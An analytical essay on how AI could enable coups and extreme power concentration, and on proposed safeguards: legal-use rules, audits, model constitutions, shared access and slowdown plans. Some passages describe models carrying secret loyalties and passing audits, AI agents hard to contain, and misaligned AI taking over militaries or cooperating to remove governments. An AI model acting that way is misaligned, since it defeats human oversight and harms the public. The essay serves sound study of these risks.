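A company preparing to overpower a state would be operating inside that state. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post on Forethought's newsletter and on LessWrong, describes this as the main obstacle for company leaders. The government can see a company becoming too powerful and can use its police, courts and army to stop it, and the company cannot move its data centres out of reach.

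It is less clear how much the American government can see. It learned of the cryptographic weaknesses from the companies themselves. In September 2026 the largest AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. In December the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). An auditor may help, but if the government relies on companies to report on themselves, it could miss the company with the most to hide.

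The objection fails altogether when the head of government is the plotter or is working with the company. nonplus attributes most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government. AI could replace some of the officials who would normally object, and Hadshar points out that an AI system may have no good way to blow the whistle. Rozenshtein argues that AI would also free a president from the practical limits that have held back earlier presidents.

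People might notice a coup coming and still fail to stop it. When the president in Davidson's story demands military AI that obeys the commander-in-chief, opponents point out that this would allow a coup. The president has loyal supporters and a record of punishing critics, so the policy goes through. Venezuela shows that this can happen without AI, even when the struggle is public. Davidson told AXRP that the country had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and that opponents of its head of state even had him jailed for a time. He returned, won re-election and ended up an autocrat.

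A working government can reasonably be expected to notice and stop a company that tries to seize power. This offers little reassurance about a coup by the head of that government, who could use the same power to take over the company.

### Whether the AI will obey

Readers who replied to Forethought's report objected that a coup carried out by AI may hand power to the AI, because the plotters would have few people to monitor it.

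Events in 2026 gave plotters some reason to doubt that they could control AI systems. OpenAI confirmed in September that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Görgen recounts. The models Axios described had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Someone who cannot keep a system out of a government website should hesitate before giving it weapons, though none of this proves that the models would act against a coup leader.

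Davidson grants that a president who knew the AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it control of a robot army. But a president who wrongly believed it was aligned might well do so, and the coup could still succeed. The elected government would fall whether or not the AI was aligned, and alignment would only affect who ruled afterwards. A coup therefore only requires the AI to obey until the old government is gone, which is much easier than solving alignment. Davidson also thinks that progress on alignment would make coups more likely mainly if everybody knew about it, because plotters would then trust the AI.

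After a coup, it might be hard to tell whether the human leader or the AI had won. One reader suggested in a reply that misaligned AI could keep a human leader in place for a while, believing he was in charge, because this would make dealing with other countries easier. Cotra describes a worse possibility, in which the AI systems that run the American and Chinese armed forces are both misaligned and, even with different goals, might cooperate to remove both governments. Doubt about whether AI would obey is therefore a strong argument against attempting a coup, but a much weaker argument that nobody will attempt one, because the people it is meant to deter may not listen.

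### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks a focus on coups misses much of the danger. In a future she described in an interview with Qureshi, the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from biased AI systems run by the big technology companies, so the candidates approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, and people vote for whoever offers the best state benefits. They are getting richer and have few complaints. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what the public gets to hear.

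Money is central to her account. A billionaire today cannot simply turn a fortune into work. People have particular skills and refuse some jobs, organisations become unwieldy beyond a certain size, and it takes decades to raise more workers. AI workers would have none of these limits. An owner with enough computing power could immediately make more copies, use them to earn more money and spend it on still more copies. Most other people's labour, the one valuable thing nobody could take from them, would lose its value.

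She also expects people to find it harder to understand what is happening, because technology will change so fast and because powerful groups may deliberately confuse them. This is her answer to the hope that everyone who dislikes extreme power concentration will unite to prevent it, since they can't organise against something they haven't recognised.

Her account avoids some of the objections to a coup because it doesn't require a robot army, or any soldier or AI system to break the law. But it does require AI to automate most or all human work, and she agrees that the result would go far beyond anything in history. No country or company is close to dominating the world economy today. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. In her milder versions, a fairly broad set of organisations takes over from elected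 governments, which would be bad for democracy but far from rule by a few people.

Writers such as O'Sullivan make nearly the opposite complaint. They think talk of superintelligence distracts from the power that companies and governments already hold. That power is substantial. 80,000 Hours notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and that the three richest men are together worth around $1 trillion. The voluntary commitments that Görgen criticises concern existing companies and products, and their weaknesses do not depend on any forecast.

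This criticism is about where people should direct their attention and doesn't challenge any of the five premises. It is strongest where present and future dangers compete for the same legislation and funding, but often they don't. Someone can want courts and legislatures to have more control over AI companies because of what the companies do now, and Hadshar herself expects today's inequalities of wealth to contribute to the larger concentration of power she fears.

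### How likely it is

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at roughly 10% over 30 years, an estimate that depends heavily on his view of AI progress. In *Tom Davidson*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, he gave perhaps a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion within five years. Anyone who thinks 50% is far too high should probably put the chance of a coup well below 10%.

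nonplus gives a higher figure for a different event, about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes through company leaders account for about 8 percentage points of this. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. An autocracy could overtake the democracies without any coup at all, so part of the 23% lies outside Davidson's question.

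The 23% is also conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and somebody having solved alignment. If there is a 50% chance that both happen, these worlds contribute about 11.5 percentage points to the overall probability, and worlds where either assumption fails could add more. The 11.5 points are close to Davidson's 10%, but the two estimates cover different events and periods, so the similarity means little.

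Davidson ranks coups as the second most important danger from AI, behind AI takeover and ahead of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He told AXRP that very few people want everyone dead, whereas many want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI by default. Because so few people work on coups, he thinks an extra person would do more good there than on AI takeover. It helps that this ranking does not need a precise probability, because both estimates rest largely on judgement. nonplus describes the ranges as wide and the method as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates.

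## Proposed safeguards and their weaknesses

Davidson and colleagues propose rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways of spreading power. The rules and their enforcement should stop AI systems from helping with a coup, whether their loyalty to the plotter is open or hidden. Spreading power should prevent a few people from having exclusive access to the strongest systems and leave others able to object when a leader breaks the rules. These safeguards have to be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help a plotter, which could happen quickly.

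### Rules for legitimate use

Rules against helping with coups could range from statutes to internal company policies. Statutes are hard to pass and hard to repeal, while a company can quickly adopt or drop a policy. Davidson and his co-authors see most promise in model specs and in the contracts through which governments buy AI. They are uncertain which rules would work best but propose some for each route to a coup, though it is not hard to imagine ways around all of them.

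| Route | Proposed rule | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | No one person commands enough military AI for a coup | The other commanders support the leader |
| Secret loyalty in military AI | AI refuses to help plant loyalties, and the armed forces use AI from several projects | One project is so far ahead that everyone uses its AI |
| Hacking of military AI | Defenders get the strongest hacking AI first and use it to secure critical systems | A defender keeps quiet about some of the flaws |
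| Rapid, secret build-up of force | Several government bodies oversee AI weapons research and any factory that could switch to weapons | The overseers do not know that the factory exists |
| Conventional military coup | AI refuses to help anyone break the law | Much of the persuasion and planning is legal |
| Backsliding to an executive coup | Government AI does not serve partisan interests | The leader presents partisan work as ordinary government business |

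An army could buy robots from five manufacturers and still depend on one AI company, if all five used that company's AI to design the robots. Davidson and colleagues therefore want military equipment to be designed with AI from several independent projects, as well as built by several manufacturers.

The broadest proposed rule is that AI should follow the law. This leaves gaps, because some steps towards a coup, such as building a secret loyalty into a model, may not be illegal and would need separate bans.

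### A disputed order

Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders military robots to seal off the parliament. His lawyers say an emergency statute authorizes the order, parliament's lawyers say it doesn't, and no court can rule before the next day.

Robots that had to obey the law would at least refuse a plainly illegal order, such as one to shoot legislators. The president would need a legal pretext, which would take time to find and give opponents something to challenge. The rule would also establish that the law takes precedence over the head of state.

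Davidson and colleagues concede that it is unclear how AI should interpret the law when people make contradictory claims about it. Someone has to decide in advance what military robots will do until a court rules. If they obey a president's order to seize a building, he will control it before the judges sit. If they do nothing, a small loyal force may be enough for him to take it. Waiting for a ruling would be dangerous in a real invasion, and it would not stop a president who had already filled the courts with allies. The AI could also settle the legal question itself, but then whoever trained it would in effect have decided a constitutional crisis.

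Rules about who can command military robots offer more protection when the president is the one trying to seize power. One design gives each junior officer command of a small group of robots, so a general can move a large force only through human subordinates. Another lets a large force act together, but only after several people have approved its orders, and a court might be able to veto unlawful ones. Both designs require the president to get other people's agreement, much as he must now, and rely less on software to interpret the law correctly. Buying robots from several suppliers would not help, because they would all be under the same commander.

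Davidson and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. The machines could fight abroad, or at home against invaders and hostile AI, but only human soldiers would deal with a human uprising. A robot could follow this rule without knowing who was right about the emergency statute. But it could also seal off a parliament without firing, so the ban would have to cover more than shooting. Another of their ideas is a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. A president who held the switch alone, however, could turn off every unit except his own.

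In the 2024 framework for the U.S. Government's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, officials called for military AI that was consistent with the president's authority as commander-in-chief and that worked within a responsible human chain of command. These aims conflict if someone in the chain thinks the president's order is illegal, and American policy in 2024 did not resolve that conflict.

### Who decides what AI refuses

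An elected president has a better claim to command an army than a software company does, and AI that refuses his orders takes away some of that authority. One reply is that unelected soldiers already have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. This is a good reply if a legislature writes the rules for refusal, but in 2026 the most detailed rules came from the companies.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should think and behave. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, singles out this encouragement to refuse as the most striking part of the document. Anthropic also counts an illegitimate seizure of power by people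 using AI, including its own employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes.

This is close to what Davidson and colleagues asked for, but Anthropic's leaders control the document. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the company does not say who has to approve changes, though he thinks it is much too early to make the text hard to amend. A critic in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's does not set out to do this. The January text also covers only the company's general-access models. Anthropic has trained others for specialised uses, so an executive who wanted more obedient AI might not need to amend the text.

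OpenAI is warier of giving its models this kind of judgement. Its *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to keeping humans in control of how AI is used and rules out uses that erode participation in civic life. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that control of AI should not rest with a few people. But OpenAI does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging morality for everyone. It also tells its models not to act as law enforcers, for instance by whistleblowing. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, want AI to alert independent people when somebody asks it to help with a coup.

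People who worry about AI takeover have a reason to prefer OpenAI's approach. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter says several acquaintances believe that a model with long-term goals may decide it has to subvert human control for the greater good, while a model that only follows its current instructions has less reason to. But a purely obedient model would also be useful to someone plotting a coup. A narrow duty to refuse, with no permission to do anything more, is probably the best compromise, though it gives up the warning that a whistleblowing AI could provide.

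A company that restricts military use of its AI can lose government business, as happened to Anthropic in early 2026. The US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted its AI contracts to allow any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It objected to such weapons because its models were not yet reliable enough, so its argument was not mainly about coups. The department replied that it intended neither use, but that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. In late February the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break.

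Davidson and colleagues count contract terms among the safeguards that a government cannot change on its own. The dispute suggests that these terms offer little protection, because a government can switch suppliers. Having several suppliers guards against a hidden loyalty in any one of them, but it also makes it easier to replace a supplier that refuses. A limit written into law by Congress would bind the department as well as every supplier. "Any lawful use" also leaves the problem of disputed orders unsolved, since the government's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was lawful.

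### Making the rules hold

AI companies already train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them. Davidson and his co-authors want the same guardrails against coups, but many requests that would help a coup look innocent on their own. Lobbying is legal, for example, and programmers have to find security flaws before they can fix them. The paper therefore recommends that companies keep logs and review them later for patterns across many sessions, taking each user's job into account.

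A model with a secret loyalty might pass all these checks because somebody had trained it to. An alignment audit is meant to catch this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. Anthropic has since built AI agents to carry out such audits. They have found planted objectives in some attempts and missed them in many others.

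These results support the demand that auditors see almost everything, including the model's internals, its training data, the code, and the code's change history. They are much weaker evidence that an audit would catch a chief executive whose AI workforce had studied the tests in advance. If companies refuse outsiders full access, Davidson and colleagues would accept a deeper audit by an internal team alongside a shallower external one, but the internal team would work for the people it might need to expose.

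Security measures could make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model. The main threat comes from senior insiders, who can demand permissions that other staff would never get. Different human teams could control different stages of development, even after AI does most of the work, and several people could review all the code. Access to versions without guardrails could require more than one person's permission. A company could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone could check whether its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, had changed. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty planted during training. Ordinary research is another weak point, because staff often train existing models further, which could undo the original rules. A designated team would test these measures together by trying to obtain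 a model without guardrails and plant a secret loyalty under realistic conditions.

A chief executive could abolish these measures. Davidson and colleagues reply that removing transparency or shared decision-making would hurt other powerful people, who could resist, and that a leader would struggle to justify scrapping a security measure that barely slows anyone down. Their better reply is that many people would seize power only if it were easy. Nathan Reeves, the director of Project Prometheus, did not start out planning a coup. A rule that two people must approve changes to training might have stopped him from drifting into one, though it would be less effective against a president who had wanted a coup for years.

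Some proponents of safeguards hope that leaders will agree to limits while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This uncertainty gives everyone a reason to agree early, but the reason weakens for anyone who begins to expect to be in that position.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating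 ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The signatories later agreed that, besides hiring auditors, they would form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. IT之家's Chinese report on the meeting, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), adds that the signatories had not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor.

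The accord's signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026) and to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways. The accord does not name misuse by a company's own leaders as a danger. An auditor could interpret "alignment" broadly enough to include secret loyalties, but one who interpreted it narrowly would pass a model that secretly serves the chief executive, because the model is doing what the person in charge of its developers intended.

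The board committee is the most likely check on an executive because it would hear from both the auditors and the internal teams. Its power depends on who controls the board. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes. None of the four layers restricts what a president may ask the companies to build.

### Sharing access without arming everyone

People can resist a plotter only if they know what the strongest systems can do and who is using them. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to give this information to a substantial number of employees, to outside experts, to the executive, and to legislators from all the major parties. The information would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

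Official access in the United States is narrower. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June 2026 order in which Trump told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. Such access helps an administration monitor companies but doesn't help Congress monitor the administration. A framework built around release dates could also miss a model that a company never releases.

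Sharing the systems themselves could also give terrorists or hostile states access to them. Davidson and his co-authors answer that access can be set at many levels between one user and the whole public, and that the right level depends on the capability. Strategic advice should usually be available to everyone. Hacking tools should go first to the people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring their use. Employees and auditors should have the AI that does AI research, so that nobody can give a model a secret loyalty too sophisticated for them to detect. Weapons research should stay restricted, but under more than one government body. This answer is convincing for strategic advice but less so for hacking tools, because each additional user might leak or misuse them.

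Cotra has two simpler proposals. The first would require a company to let anyone buy whatever model it uses internally. The second would require it to train its models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. A third party would have to verify both. She prefers these to keeping several companies at the same level, which would be hard to arrange and would leave each company less time for safety in a tight race.

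Her first proposal directly targets exclusive access, but it conflicts with the safety argument for withholding dangerous models. A company could comply by not using a model until it was safe to sell, which would slow research and might be a good thing. Even with equal access to a model, the company with the most chips would still have more power because it could run the most copies. The second proposal leaves the disputed order unresolved. One reader, Linch, replied that partial or full nationalisation was a more likely danger, with the executive branch deciding what the most advanced AI is trained to value.

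A single government-backed project could avoid racing domestic rivals, invest more in safety and better protect its models from foreign spies. It would also be a single point of failure, as Project Prometheus was. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising unless other risks make it necessary. If a project is centralised anyway, they want courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries to oversee it, several organisations to sell access to its systems, and its senior officials to check one another. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also recommends a response plan for internal power grabs. Such a plan is useful only if someone other than the project's director can activate it.

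### Slowing down, or stopping

Many of these safeguards need time. To provide it, Kokotajlo's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China agree to prevent rapid intelligence explosions, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years. According to 80,000 Hours, the deal would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies and be able to check what the others were doing.

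Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but keep customers' conversations private. In Axios' *First look*, an article on the plan's launch, Kokotajlo says companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then see what values a company was giving its AI, which would make a secret loyalty much harder to plant. Slower progress and open research would also let other companies and countries catch up, so no single project would build an overwhelming lead.

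The plan considers verification feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. It estimates that the equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new centre. Its strangest proposal is that each side should be able to destroy the other's new capacity if the agreement collapses, since the world would by then have far more computing power and a renewed race would go even faster. They could do this with kill switches or by putting the data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

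Something like Plan A has an estimated 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The plan would guard best against coups by company leaders. Inspectors who verify training runs would not stop a president from openly putting a robot army under his own command, and each government would still control regulation at home.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the Team Human campaign, which demands a more modest measure, an international agreement to slow AI down.

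An effective ban on superintelligence would prevent the most extreme kind of exclusive access, but a government that cheated could gain that access while everyone else complied. A coup also might not require superintelligence, since AI that only matched human abilities could replace soldiers and officials. Plan A has the same weakness. In its scenario, countries pause in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top human experts, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Most of the people who could once have hindered a coup by refusing to cooperate would no longer hold the jobs that gave them that power.
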